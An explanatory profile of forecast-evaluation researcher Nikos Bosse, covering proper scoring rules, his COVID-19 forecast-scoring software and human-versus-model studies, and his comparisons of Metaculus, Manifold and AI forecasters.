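# Nikos Bosse: from scoring epidemic forecasts to testing AI forecasters

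## Career, collaborators and the basic measure of a forecast

Nikos Ioannis Bosse is a medical doctor and researcher who works on forecast evaluation, the study of how to tell good forecasts from bad ones once the outcomes are known. He came to the subject through epidemiology, writing his doctorate on COVID-19 forecasts at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). He then did research for Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, and has since worked at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters.

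It is hard to judge a probability forecast from a single outcome. If someone gave a peace deal a 70% chance and the deal fell through, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Judging a forecaster's skill requires scoring many forecasts with a formula and comparing the scores with another forecaster's. Researchers supplied probability forecasts to public health officials during the pandemic, and companies now offer forecasts made by language models, so the choice of formula also matters to people who rely on forecasts without knowing how they are scored.

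### Medicine and the doctorate

Bosse took his MD at the University of Göttingen in Germany. His FutureSearch staff profile, *Nikos Bosse*, lists his second degree as a "PhD Statistics". The label is loose, because he submitted his thesis, *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024), in LSHTM's Department of Infectious Disease Epidemiology, as a member of the Epiforecasts research group. He signed the thesis declaration on June 29, 2024. Much of the content is statistical, which may explain the label.

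Sebastian Funk, a professor of infectious disease dynamics at LSHTM, supervised the thesis with Anne Cori of Imperial College London and Edwin van Leeuwen, a mathematical modeller at Public Health England. Sam Abbott of LSHTM and Johannes Bracher of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology advised Bosse. In his acknowledgements, Bosse named Abbott as one of the main reasons he started the PhD and thanked him for countless hours of work on *scoringutils*, the forecast-scoring software package that came out of the doctorate. He also thanked Bracher for countless discussions of scoring rules.

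The thesis grew out of the response to COVID-19, when researchers were sending forecasts to decision makers without knowing which kinds of model would work or how best to grade the results. Two of its four papers are about grading forecasts, and the other two compare human judgement with computer models.

Bosse was working on the epidemic within months of its start. The page *Nikos I. Bosse* on the MaRDI portal, a mathematics database, lists two of his papers from June 2020 on the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. It is less clear when he enrolled for his doctorate, but he was a PhD student by December 2021, when a well-known blog gave him a small grant.

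### Metaculus and the public projects

Metaculus is an open forecasting platform that has run since 2015, according to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*. Its users assign probabilities to questions about politics, science and technology, and the site combines their answers into one forecast. It scores everyone once the outcome is known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Metaculus had held four quarterly tournaments in which AI bots and the site's best human forecasters answered the same questions.

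FutureSearch credits Bosse with developing "Research Strategy" at Metaculus while he was earning his MD and PhD. He earned the MD first, and the byline of his essay on the Metaculus site already describes him as a medical doctor and a researcher at Metaculus.

The start of the job is harder to date. In *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, a comparison of two rival sites, Bosse disclosed that he worked for Metaculus. An index of the blog Astral Codex Ten shows that the blog had cited the comparison by April 25, 2023, so he had joined Metaculus by then, and possibly a good deal earlier.

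Most of the record of Bosse's public projects is also on Astral Codex Ten, which is written by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. On December 28, 2021, Alexander announced the winners of a grant programme that had drawn 656 applications. His post, *ACX Grants Results*, lists a $5,000 grant to Bosse to start a wiki about forecasting. Alexander wanted something like Investopedia, the reference site for investors, with articles on technical topics such as scoring rules, interviews with exceptionally accurate forecasters, and links to existing platforms and prediction markets.

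The wiki fell short of that. A year later, Bosse reported in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* that it existed and had an active community, but that he had stalled for some months while he pursued other projects. He rated its progress 4 out of 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average grantee chose 6.5. Alexander had received no reply from Bosse by the time of the blog's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) carried on June 29, 2025. Alexander found the wiki still online but "not very active".

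Bosse also created the Metaculus Alert bot, a smaller tool that had more visible use, at least for a while. Three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) opened with a list of how far forecasts about the war had moved in two weeks. The forecast chance that Kyiv would fall by April had dropped from 69% to 14%. Alexander recommended the bot to readers who liked their news in this format and thanked Bosse for creating it. He recommended it again in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022).

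One of the projects that took Bosse's time away from the wiki may have been a database of base rates. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, and many forecasters start from one before they look at the details of a case. Bosse, writing as nikos (2022), announced in *Creating a database for base rates* on December 12, 2022 that he was coordinating three professional forecasters who were collecting base rates. They had in mind categories such as protests that did or did not bring down a regime, elections with small margins, and diseases that jump from animals to people.

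Part of the purpose was to test how well base rates predict, because forecasters use them all the time but Bosse saw little systematic research on the question. He proposed to build a forecast from the first part of each historical record and score it on the rest. One candidate method was Laplace's rule, which in its simplest form gives an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening in the next trial.

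### FutureSearch

Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips, who both came from Metaculus, founded FutureSearch in August 2023. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel Schwarz*, Schwarz had been Metaculus's chief technology officer since October 2022, after running an internal prediction market at Google, and Phillips had led its AI team. FutureSearch raised $5.79 million in seed funding in December 2024. It runs forecasting agents and Stockfisher, a service that forecasts companies' cash flows for investors.

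An early version of its forecaster, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), prompted a language model to pick a suitable class of past events, estimate the base rate in that class, find the most important recent news, and adjust the probability to reflect that news. Alexander tried four questions and found three of the answers plausible. The fourth question was whether the Honduran charter city of Próspera would have 10,000 residents by the start of 2026. The system gave a probability of 35%, while Alexander would have said about 5%. It had based its estimate on other special economic zones without looking up Próspera's population.

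Bosse cannot have joined FutureSearch before August 2023, when the company began. A computer science bibliography, *Nikos I. Bosse*, lists a 2024 paper of his on testing AI agents that do research on the open web, which suggests that he had moved to this kind of work by then. The first firm date is January 2026, when Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave FutureSearch as their affiliation in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The company's undated profile gives his title as research engineer.

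The move kept him among people he knew. Phillips and Tom Liptay had commented on his comparison of Metaculus with Manifold before FutureSearch was founded, and Phillips and Schwarz are co-authors of the 2026 paper, along with Peter Mühlbacher and Jack Wildman. Bosse analysed Metaculus's accuracy while he worked there, and he now tests AI forecasters at a company that builds them. This doesn't justify dismissing the findings, but it is a reason to look at how he and his colleagues did the scoring.

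### How to score a probability

In his thesis, Bosse described a forecast as "a stated belief about the future". A point forecast states a single number, such as 12,000 new cases next week. A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes, which shows how unsure the forecaster is. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is just the probability of yes.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades such a forecast against what happened. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the most common one for yes-or-no questions. Take the forecast probability *q*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference:

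(*q* − *o*)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster really believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, she expects to score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. If she shades her answer to 60%, her expected score worsens to 0.22, and if she exaggerates to 90% it worsens to 0.25. In general, for a belief *p* and a stated probability *q*, the expected score is

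*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero only when she states exactly what she believes. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their beliefs.

Plausible formulas can fail the test. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between forecast and outcome, and the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. A tournament that used this rule would encourage entrants to overstate their confidence.

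In his Metaculus essay, Bosse used a proper rule other than the Brier score: the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not, with lower scores being better. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score. Both rules reward honesty, but they can rank the same two people differently. Bosse therefore argued in his thesis for choosing a measure that captures what the users of a forecast care about.

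The other term in the formula, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance of the event, is the part of the score that no skill can remove. Even an ideal forecaster averages 0.21 on questions where that chance is 70%, but about 0.05 where it is 95%. A low Brier score on its own therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster was skilled or the questions were easy. Comparisons are safest when the forecasters have answered the same questions.

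The formula also shows the limits of some tests. In early 2024 FutureSearch wanted to measure its new system's accuracy without waiting for events to play out. The company told Astral Codex Ten that it had treated the crowd's current forecast as the true probability, calculated the Brier score its system should expect, and compared this with the scores of Metaculus users. It called the results very preliminary, and had found only 55 suitable questions across six platforms. When the crowd's forecast is used as *p*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by agreeing with the crowd, so such a test can show that a system beats the average user but not that it beats the crowd.

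Scoring forecasts against real outcomes avoids that problem but introduces luck. Bosse and colleagues give the example of comparing a well-calibrated forecast of 70% with a poorly calibrated one of 60%. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) When the true chance is 70%, the better forecast scores 0.07 better if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it does not. Its average advantage is only 0.01 per question, which a few unlucky outcomes can hide, so a fair comparison needs a great many questions.

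Yes-or-no questions are simple to grade, but Bosse first had to score forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, numbers that could take almost any value and could double within weeks.

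## Scoring epidemic forecasts: the doctoral work

During the COVID-19 pandemic, research teams sent weekly forecasts of cases and deaths to Forecast Hubs, which collected them in a common format and combined them into a single forecast called an ensemble, for example by taking their median. The US had a hub, Germany and Poland shared one, and a third covered Europe. Bosse wrote *scoringutils* to grade such forecasts. In his thesis, he also proposed a change to the usual way of grading them and tested whether people using a web app could forecast the epidemic as well as the hubs' computer models.

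### The quantile format and scoringutils

The hubs asked for each forecast as 23 quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. If a team gives 15,000 as its 0.9 quantile for next week's cases, it sees a 90% chance of fewer than 15,000 cases. The quantile levels ran from 0.01 to 0.99 and included the median.

Many computer models produce a forecast as a set of simulated outcomes, which must be very large to describe unlikely extremes accurately. Quantiles need far less storage, but as Bosse points out, they lose information about how outcomes move together, such as whether a bad week in one country tends to coincide with a bad week in a neighboring country.

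*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) presented scoringutils as the first package with extensive support for this format in R, a programming language for statistics. Some older packages accepted only forecasts from particular kinds of model. Others computed scores but gave little help with comparing many forecasters across countries and weeks.

The user supplies a table in which each row holds one predicted value, its quantile level, the value later observed and the name of the model, so a full hub forecast takes up 23 rows. The package uses the remaining columns, such as country, date and target, to identify which rows belong to the same forecast. If a user deletes the column that separates cases from deaths, for example, each model appears to have made two forecasts of the same thing, and the package reports an error. Once the table passes the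 checks, the package computes the scores and averages them by model, country or any other column.

It also reports diagnostics, including coverage and bias, that help a modeller see what to fix. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside a given interval. A forecaster's 50% intervals should contain about half of the outcomes, and a much lower share means the forecaster was overconfident. Bias runs from −1 (the whole forecast was too low) to 1 (the whole forecast was too high).

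A team that skips the weeks that are hard to forecast will look good in a simple average of scores. The package therefore compares models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both made, and divides one model's score by the other's. The geometric mean of a model's ratios is its relative skill. An average model has a relative skill of 1, and lower values are better.

The software has stayed in use since the emergency ended, and Bosse still maintains it. *Utilities for Scoring and Assessing Predictions* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 releases from June 14, 2020 to version 2.3.0 on September 27, 2026, and about 3,050 downloads in the month before December 3, 2026. Bosse has made 2,178 of the recorded changes to the code, compared with 338 by Sam Abbott, the next most active contributor. The latest release added tools for missing forecasts and fixed a number of bugs, several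 of which had produced wrong scores without any warning. Other software requires the package, including hubEvals, a tool for evaluating hub forecasts (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *scoringutils*).

### From intervals to the weighted interval score

The hubs' quantiles pair up into intervals around the median. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, for instance, are the ends of a 90% interval. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − *α*, the interval score is

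IS = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) · max(*l* − *y*, 0) + (2/*α*) · max(*y* − *u*, 0)

The first term is the width of the interval. The second penalizes overprediction, when the outcome falls below the interval, and the third penalizes underprediction, when the outcome falls above it. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a team gives a 90% interval of 800 to 1,500 cases, so *α* is 0.1. If 1,200 cases occur, the team scores 700, the width of the interval. If 1,600 occur, it scores 700 + 20 × 100 = 2,700. For a 50% interval, the multiplier would be 4 instead of 20, because outcomes should fall outside such an interval half the time.

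The multiplier also makes the score proper. Raising the upper end by one case always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/*α* whenever the outcome is still higher. The added width and the expected reduction in penalty are equal when the chance of a higher outcome is *α*/2. For a 90% interval that is 5%, so the best place for the upper end is the forecaster's true 0.95 quantile.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines all the intervals with the median *m*:

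WIS = [½ · |*y* − *m*| + Σ (*α*ₖ/2) · ISₖ] / (*K* + ½)

Here *K* is the number of intervals, which is 11 for the hubs' 23 quantiles. If a forecaster gives the same number for every quantile, the formula reduces to |*y* − *m*|, the ordinary absolute error. The WIS therefore extends the absolute error to forecasts that express uncertainty, and is measured in cases or deaths. It also splits into penalties for interval width, overprediction and underprediction, so a modeller can see why a forecast did badly.

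With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the WIS approaches an older measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**(*x* ≥ *y*))² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *x*, and **1**(*x* ≥ *y*) is 1 if the observed outcome *y* was at most *x* and 0 if not. The squared difference is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "will the number be at most *x*?", and the integral adds up these scores over every *x*.

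The log score would have been another option, but it is hard to compute from quantiles and gives no credit for near misses. In an example in the thesis, two people forecast how many points a team will score, and both give the same probability to the actual result, 2. One puts most of the remaining probability on numbers close to 2, and the other spreads it as far as 10. Both get a log score of 1.05, but the first forecast has a CRPS of 0.23 and the second has a CRPS of 1.53.

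### Scoring growth instead of counts

The WIS measures distance in cases, so the same relative error gets a worse score when case counts are higher. Suppose a forecaster predicts 120 cases and 100 occur, and elsewhere predicts 1,200 and 1,000 occur. Both forecasts are 20% too high, but the absolute errors are 20 and 200. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) proposed taking the natural logarithm of the forecast and the observation before computing the score. Both errors are then log(1.2), or about 0.18.

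The logarithm suits epidemics because infections multiply. If cases start at *y*₀ and grow at an average rate *r* for a time *t*, they reach *y*₀ · exp(*rt*). A forecaster who starts from the same *y*₀ but expects a rate *r*′ makes a log error of *t* · |*r*′ − *r*|, so the score measures how well they predicted the growth rate. Absolute error penalizes underestimating growth, as when a forecaster misses a surge, less than overestimating it by the same amount. When the true count is 2,000, forecasts of 1,000 and 4,000 misjudge the growth rate equally, but the high forecast has twice the absolute error.

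Averages of absolute scores have a related problem, because large countries and epidemic peaks produce bigger errors and so dominate the result. In European Hub data, Bosse and colleagues found that the WIS for case forecasts two weeks ahead was roughly proportional to the predicted median raised to the power of 0.88. By that relationship, a forecast of around 100,000 cases would typically score about 3,000 times worse than a forecast of around 10. On the log scale, the typical scores differed only by a factor of about two.

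Zero has no logarithm, so they first added 1 to every forecast and observation. The size of this offset matters when counts are small. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest countries carried the most weight, and with a very large offset the results resembled those without a logarithm. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes the score improper. In a simulation where the correct spread was 1, forecasters got their best expected score by stating a spread of 0.9, so they gained by overstating their certainty.

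To test the effect of the logarithm in practice, they rescored seven models that had forecast cases and deaths in 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. The models' ranking mostly stayed the same for a single forecast, but changed noticeably when they averaged scores over many weeks and countries. One model, ILM-EKF, tended to overpredict cases and did better on the log scale. The hub's simple baseline model did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases, and an interval that reaches zero is very wide in relative terms. The hub's own ensemble came first under both methods. That is reassuring for officials who relied on it, but the team had removed about 13% of the observations as data anomalies, along with a small number of extremely inaccurate forecasts that it said a normal evaluation should keep.

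Bosse and his co-authors recommend scoring forecasts on the log scale as well as the ordinary one. Absolute errors still matter more when someone has to provide for a number of people. A region that is 200 hospital beds short is in worse trouble than one that is 20 short, even if both forecasts missed by the same percentage. As Bosse notes in the thesis, underpredicting hospital admissions may also do more harm than overpredicting them. A standard score may not reflect that difference. The log scale seems the better choice for judging who understands where an epidemic is heading, except where counts are close to zero.

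### People against models in Germany and Poland

Researchers who build epidemic models use a good deal of judgement when they choose assumptions and adjust results that look implausible. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what the modelling adds to this judgement. From October 12, 2020 to March 1, 2021, volunteers used a web app to forecast weekly cases and deaths in both countries, one to four weeks ahead. They saw recent data, chose a median and set the width of the uncertainty around it. Each week, the team averaged the volunteers' quantiles into a crowd forecast and sent it to the German and Polish forecast hub.

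Thirty-two people took part, 17 of whom called themselves experts in forecasting, epidemiology or statistics. A typical target received only six forecasts, and most people stopped after their first week. The only two who took part every week were among the study's authors.

The team also submitted two models that it deliberately did not adjust once they were running. The renewal model estimated the reproduction number *R*ₜ (new infections per infected person) and assumed that it would stay constant. The convolution model, which covered only deaths, predicted them as a fraction of earlier reported cases, spread over the usual delay between a positive test and a death. The team compared forecasters with an ensemble of the other teams' models, about five on average. Relative WIS is a forecaster's average WIS divided by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means the forecaster did better than the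 ensemble.

In forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd scored 0.89 on cases and the renewal model 1.40. On deaths, the convolution model scored 1.22, the crowd 1.26 and the renewal model 1.79, all worse than the ensemble. The authors suggest that people are good at anticipating changes that are hard to model but are worse at judging how cases turn into deaths. The forecasts for Germany in November 2020 fit the first part of this explanation. Nobody predicted the peak, but the crowd adjusted fastest once cases stopped rising, possibly because its members knew about the partial lockdown that Germany had announced on November 2 and about stricter rules for testing.

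However, the crowd was badly overconfident. For forecasts two weeks ahead, its 50% intervals contained 36% of the case counts and its 90% intervals contained 55%. At four weeks, the figures were 5% and 38%. The crowd did well on the WIS because its central estimates were good. The authors suggest that widening people's intervals afterwards might improve such forecasts.

The 11% lead on cases is weak evidence of a general advantage. The study covered 21 weeks, and a few very large errors strongly influenced the averages, which the team computed without taking logarithms. The crowd was also an ensemble, which gave it an edge over the two single models, though not over the hub's ensemble. The more useful finding may be that people and models worked well together. Adding the crowd and the renewal model to the hub's ensemble cut its WIS for two-week-ahead case forecasts by about 10% but barely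 changed its score for deaths. The convolution model would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts, even though on its own it was less accurate than the ensemble.

### The UK Crowd Forecasting Challenge

For the follow-up, the team advertised a public tournament with prizes of £100, £50 and £25, a leaderboard and weekly reminder emails. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) report in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* that 90 people, 21 of them self-described experts, submitted forecasts of UK cases and deaths between May 24 and August 16, 2021. The median week had 17 participants. Again, most people forecast only once. The researchers themselves supplied 118 of the 535 forecasts.

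Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, as before, or forecast *R*ₜ and let a model work out the rest. The combined crowd forecast was the median of everything they submitted. This is how each did two weeks ahead, relative to the European hub's ensemble:

| Forecast | Cases, ordinary WIS | Cases, log WIS | Deaths, ordinary WIS | Deaths, log WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined crowd | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
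| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| *R*ₜ forecasts | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |

Whether the hub or the crowd scored better on cases depends on the scale. Cases rose quickly, peaked on July 17 and then fell, and all the forecasters predicted too many cases after the peak. The hub's forecasts tended to be lower than the crowd's. This helped the hub on the ordinary score, which is dominated by errors after the peak, but hurt it on the log scale, which gives more weight to errors during the rise. Four weeks ahead, however, the hub's ensemble beat the crowd on cases under both scores.

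The pattern from Germany and Poland, where people were ahead on cases and behind on deaths, did not reappear. On the ordinary score from the first study, the direct forecasts were slightly worse than the hub on cases and better on deaths. One possible reason is that people adapted faster than some of the models to the share of cases ending in death, which was changing quickly that summer. Deaths also rose steadily throughout, which may have made them easy to predict. The comparison is also less clean than the first one because the hub's ensemble included the combined crowd forecast, which probably made the two look more alike than they were.

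Expertise made little consistent difference. The self-described experts forecast cases somewhat better than the others. For deaths, they did better on the ordinary score but worse on the log score. Pooling both groups gave better two-week forecasts than either group alone.

Bosse and colleagues interpret the close scores as a sign that a mixed crowd can match an ensemble of models built by specialists, which could help early in an outbreak, before good models exist. They also note that the models can match an engaged crowd. This second point seems more important for routine forecasting, because the hubs kept forecasts coming for almost three years, while the crowd studies lasted months and struggled to keep their volunteers.

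### Forecasting the reproduction number

The *R*ₜ option was meant to let people judge how fast the virus would spread, given new rules or changes in behaviour, while a computer handled the reporting delays and the arithmetic. Participants started from a model's estimate of *R*ₜ and adjusted it for the two previous weeks and the four weeks ahead. The software simulated infections from these values, turned the infections into reported cases, and calculated deaths from the cases.

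It worked about as well as direct forecasting for cases but badly for deaths, where its WIS was about twice the hub's. The 50% interval contained the outcome in only two of the 13 two-week death forecasts.

Much of the problem probably lay in how the software converted cases to deaths. It estimated the ratio of deaths to cases from the previous four weeks and kept it constant for the next four, but the ratio was changing. Vaccination lowered it, the new Delta variant may have raised it, and the European football championship shifted infections towards younger people. Participants could not adjust the ratio. The app showed them the case numbers that their *R*ₜ values implied but not the deaths, because the team had run out of development time.

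The result therefore doesn't show that people are bad at forecasting *R*ₜ. The good result for cases is also hard to interpret, because participants could have adjusted *R*ₜ until the case curve looked right, which amounts to forecasting cases directly. The paper suggests feeding people's direct case forecasts into the same death model to show how much of the error came from that model.

Small samples limit all of these comparisons. The UK study covered one country for 13 weeks, different people took part in different weeks, and the differences between methods were mostly small compared with the variation in any single method's performance. Participants in both studies could consult models, so the "human" forecasts were not purely human. The researchers also made many choices after the fact, such as how to combine forecasts and which scale and horizon to report. They acknowledge that ranking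 the UK participants on the ordinary WIS instead of the log version would have changed who won the prize money, and they recommend that future studies register their scoring plans in advance.

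## Telling which forecaster is better: the work at Metaculus

At Metaculus, Bosse compared forecasters and forecasting platforms. One side almost always scores better in such a comparison, so the hard part is knowing whether its lead reflects skill or luck. His results describe Metaculus and a rival site, Manifold Markets, in 2023 and may not hold for either today.

### How many questions a comparison needs

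In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse had the reader imagine being Odysseus, who must decide how many questions to put to the oracles of Delphi and Dodona to choose between them. Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so Bosse simulated events with probabilities he set himself.

In each of 1,000 runs, Bosse's simulation drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and decided each event at random according to its probability. A perfect forecaster always stated the true probability. Four others stated it with random noise, at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Bosse added the noise to the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because moving a forecast from 94.5% to 99.5% changes the odds much more than moving it from 50% to 55%. The first raises the odds from about 17:1 to 199:1, and the second from 1:1 to 11:9. At noise level 0.5, a typical error turns 50% into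 62% or 38%, but turns 95% into 97% or 92%. The forecaster with this noise level was off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

Bosse scored every forecaster with the log score and used a paired t-test to compare each of the others with the perfect forecaster. The test averages the differences between the two forecasters' scores over all *n* questions, then divides that average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*. A result beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good forecasters would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

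Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test result was statistically significant in fewer than half of the runs. The better forecaster usually had the better average score, but luck could reverse the order. In a tournament of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with noise level 0.5 did so about 24% of the time. Telling forecasters apart is even harder in real tournaments, because the questions are often correlated and so provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

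A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum showed the same thing without a simulation. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 45%, and a second always says 55%. The second forecaster is worse but wins whenever more than half of the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 events and still 8% with 201.

Another reader of the Metaculus essay asked whether anyone should care about a difference that can't be detected with 100 questions. Bosse replied that being consistently off by 10 percentage points matters, and that even an error that large is hard to detect with standard tests.

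A rough calculation, offered here as an illustration, supports him. For the forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 70%, the difference in Brier score from a perfect forecast averages 0.01 but has a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a single question. In general, for a true chance *p* and a forecast *q*, the expected loss is (*q* − *p*)² and the standard deviation is 2|*q* − *p*|√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The number of independent questions needed is therefore about

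*n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*) · *z*²/(*q* − *p*)²

where *z* is 1.96 for an even chance of a significant result and 2.80 for an 80% chance. With a true chance of 70%, this gives:

| Size of the error | Questions for an even chance of significance | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | 165 |
| 10 points | 320 | 660 |
| 5 points | 1,290 | 2,640 |

Halving the size of an error quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. An error of 10 percentage points can still change a decision. If two forecasts fall on either side of 65%, an official who would order an evacuation at 65% would act on only one of them.

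A third reader argued that the lack of a statistically significant difference was itself evidence of a small gap in skill. He said the average scores of the top 20 forecasters in a recent Metaculus tournament differed by about 0.05, which he considered comparable to the gap between the perfect forecaster and the noisiest one. Bosse did not answer this. If real differences are that large, comparisons need fewer questions than Bosse's milder examples suggest. But some of the spread in a single tournament's scores is due to luck, so the spread probably exaggerates the differences in skill.

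The simulation has since been used to judge tests of AI. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cited the 24% figure when criticizing a comparison of language models with people that used only 30 questions. Bosse and colleagues used 1,499 questions in their 2026 paper.

### Metaculus against Manifold Markets

Manifold is a prediction market where users bet play money on outcomes, and the market price serves as the forecast. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. The two sites rarely have identical questions, but David Glidden had built a bot that copied some Metaculus questions to Manifold. For *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, published on March 3, 2023, Bosse collected the bot's 64 resolved yes-or-no questions.

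Both forecasts changed while a question was open, so he averaged the Brier score over the period when both sites had it open:

(1/*T*) ∫ (*p*ₜ − *y*)² d*t*

Here *p*ₜ is the forecast at time *t*, *y* is the outcome and *T* is the length of the period. A site gets a better score if its forecast moves towards the right answer earlier.

Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions. The log scores, 0.274 and 0.343, gave the same order. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.00013, so two equally accurate sites would show a gap this large about once in 7,600 comparisons. A paired test based on ranks gave an even smaller p-value. Bosse also ran a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 64 questions at random from his set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap. Metaculus was ahead in all 100,000 samples.

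Although the simulation called for hundreds of questions, 64 were enough here because the gap between the sites was larger and more consistent. It was more than twice the 0.01 in the calculation above, and the t-test result implies that it varied only about half as much from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. The two sites' forecasts usually followed similar paths, so chance had less effect on the comparison.

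However, all three tests treat the questions as independent, and many were about the war in Ukraine, so a single turn in the war could have helped one site on several questions. By a rough calculation, the t-test result would stop being significant if the 64 questions carried only as much information as 17 independent ones. That would take a lot of correlation, so the lead on these questions was probably not just luck.

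It is less clear how far the result extends to other questions. In the comments on *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, Glidden said he had picked questions by personal preference, mostly from Metaculus's effective altruism category and about Ukraine. Metaculus users had therefore already found these questions interesting. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on them, while some Manifold markets went stale. Bosse found no clear relationship between the number of forecasters and which site did better. When a reader asked whether Metaculus would still win with equal numbers of forecasters, Bosse leaned towards yes but called this "mere intuition".

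Bosse disclosed that he worked at Metaculus and wrote that he didn't think this had affected the analysis, "but then of course I'd think that". He published his code, so others can check the calculations, but they can't use it to correct for the choice of questions. He also warned that the gap might not last, since anyone could write a bot that traded on Manifold using Metaculus's forecasts.

In a later contest that avoided the selection problem, Scott Alexander put the same 50 questions about 2023 to both sites and to about 3,300 readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Metaculus finished at the 99.5th percentile of the entrants and Manifold at the 89th. Manifold's markets averaged about 150 participants each, so a lack of traders is a less convincing explanation for its lower rank here. However, the Metaculus entry weighted users by their past performance,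 unlike the Community Prediction in Bosse's study. The contest therefore supports his ranking of the two sites but is weak evidence of the size of the gap he measured.

Metaculus later tried to deal with correlated questions directly. In Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, a plan for comparing AI bots with people in 2024 that thanks Bosse for advice on statistics, each of *N* logically related questions gets a weight of

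log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 independent questions. A group of 64 counts as about six. The t-test then uses these weights. The formula is a rule of thumb, and Metaculus admits that reasonable people might choose other weights. The choice can change a bot's ranking a great deal. One bot that had answered more than 100 questions fell from 18th place to 36th once the weights were applied.

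The plan also leaves out questions that resolve early. Suppose a tournament asks whether each of 100 events will happen within ten years, and each has a 20% chance. After a year, about two have happened and none can have resolved as "no" yet, so a forecaster who said 50% every time scores better than one who correctly said 20%.

### A few top forecasters against the crowd

Bosse tested whether it is better to ask only the best forecasters and ignore everyone else. He used Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, of which 1,033 had at least 50 forecasters. For each question, he ranked the users by their reputation before it opened and took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 as the "Best". He combined their forecasts using the same recency-weighted median as the Community Prediction, did the same for everyone else, the "Rest", and compared the two groups' average Brier scores.

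Groups of five top forecasters always did worse on average than the Rest. Groups of ten did better on questions with few forecasters and worse on questions with many. Groups of thirty beat the Rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no group of the Best did so on questions with more than 200. The Best never clearly beat the full Community Prediction, and they did worse than it on average on questions with at least 100 forecasters.

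Still, the crowd did worse without the top forecasters. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse when Bosse removed the users with the lowest reputations. He suspected that this mostly removed newcomers, who start with a reputation of −0.5, rather than bad forecasters.

Past performance was more useful for weighting forecasters than for excluding them. The Metaculus Prediction, a separate formula, gave more weight to users with better records and pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It beat the other methods in most comparisons.

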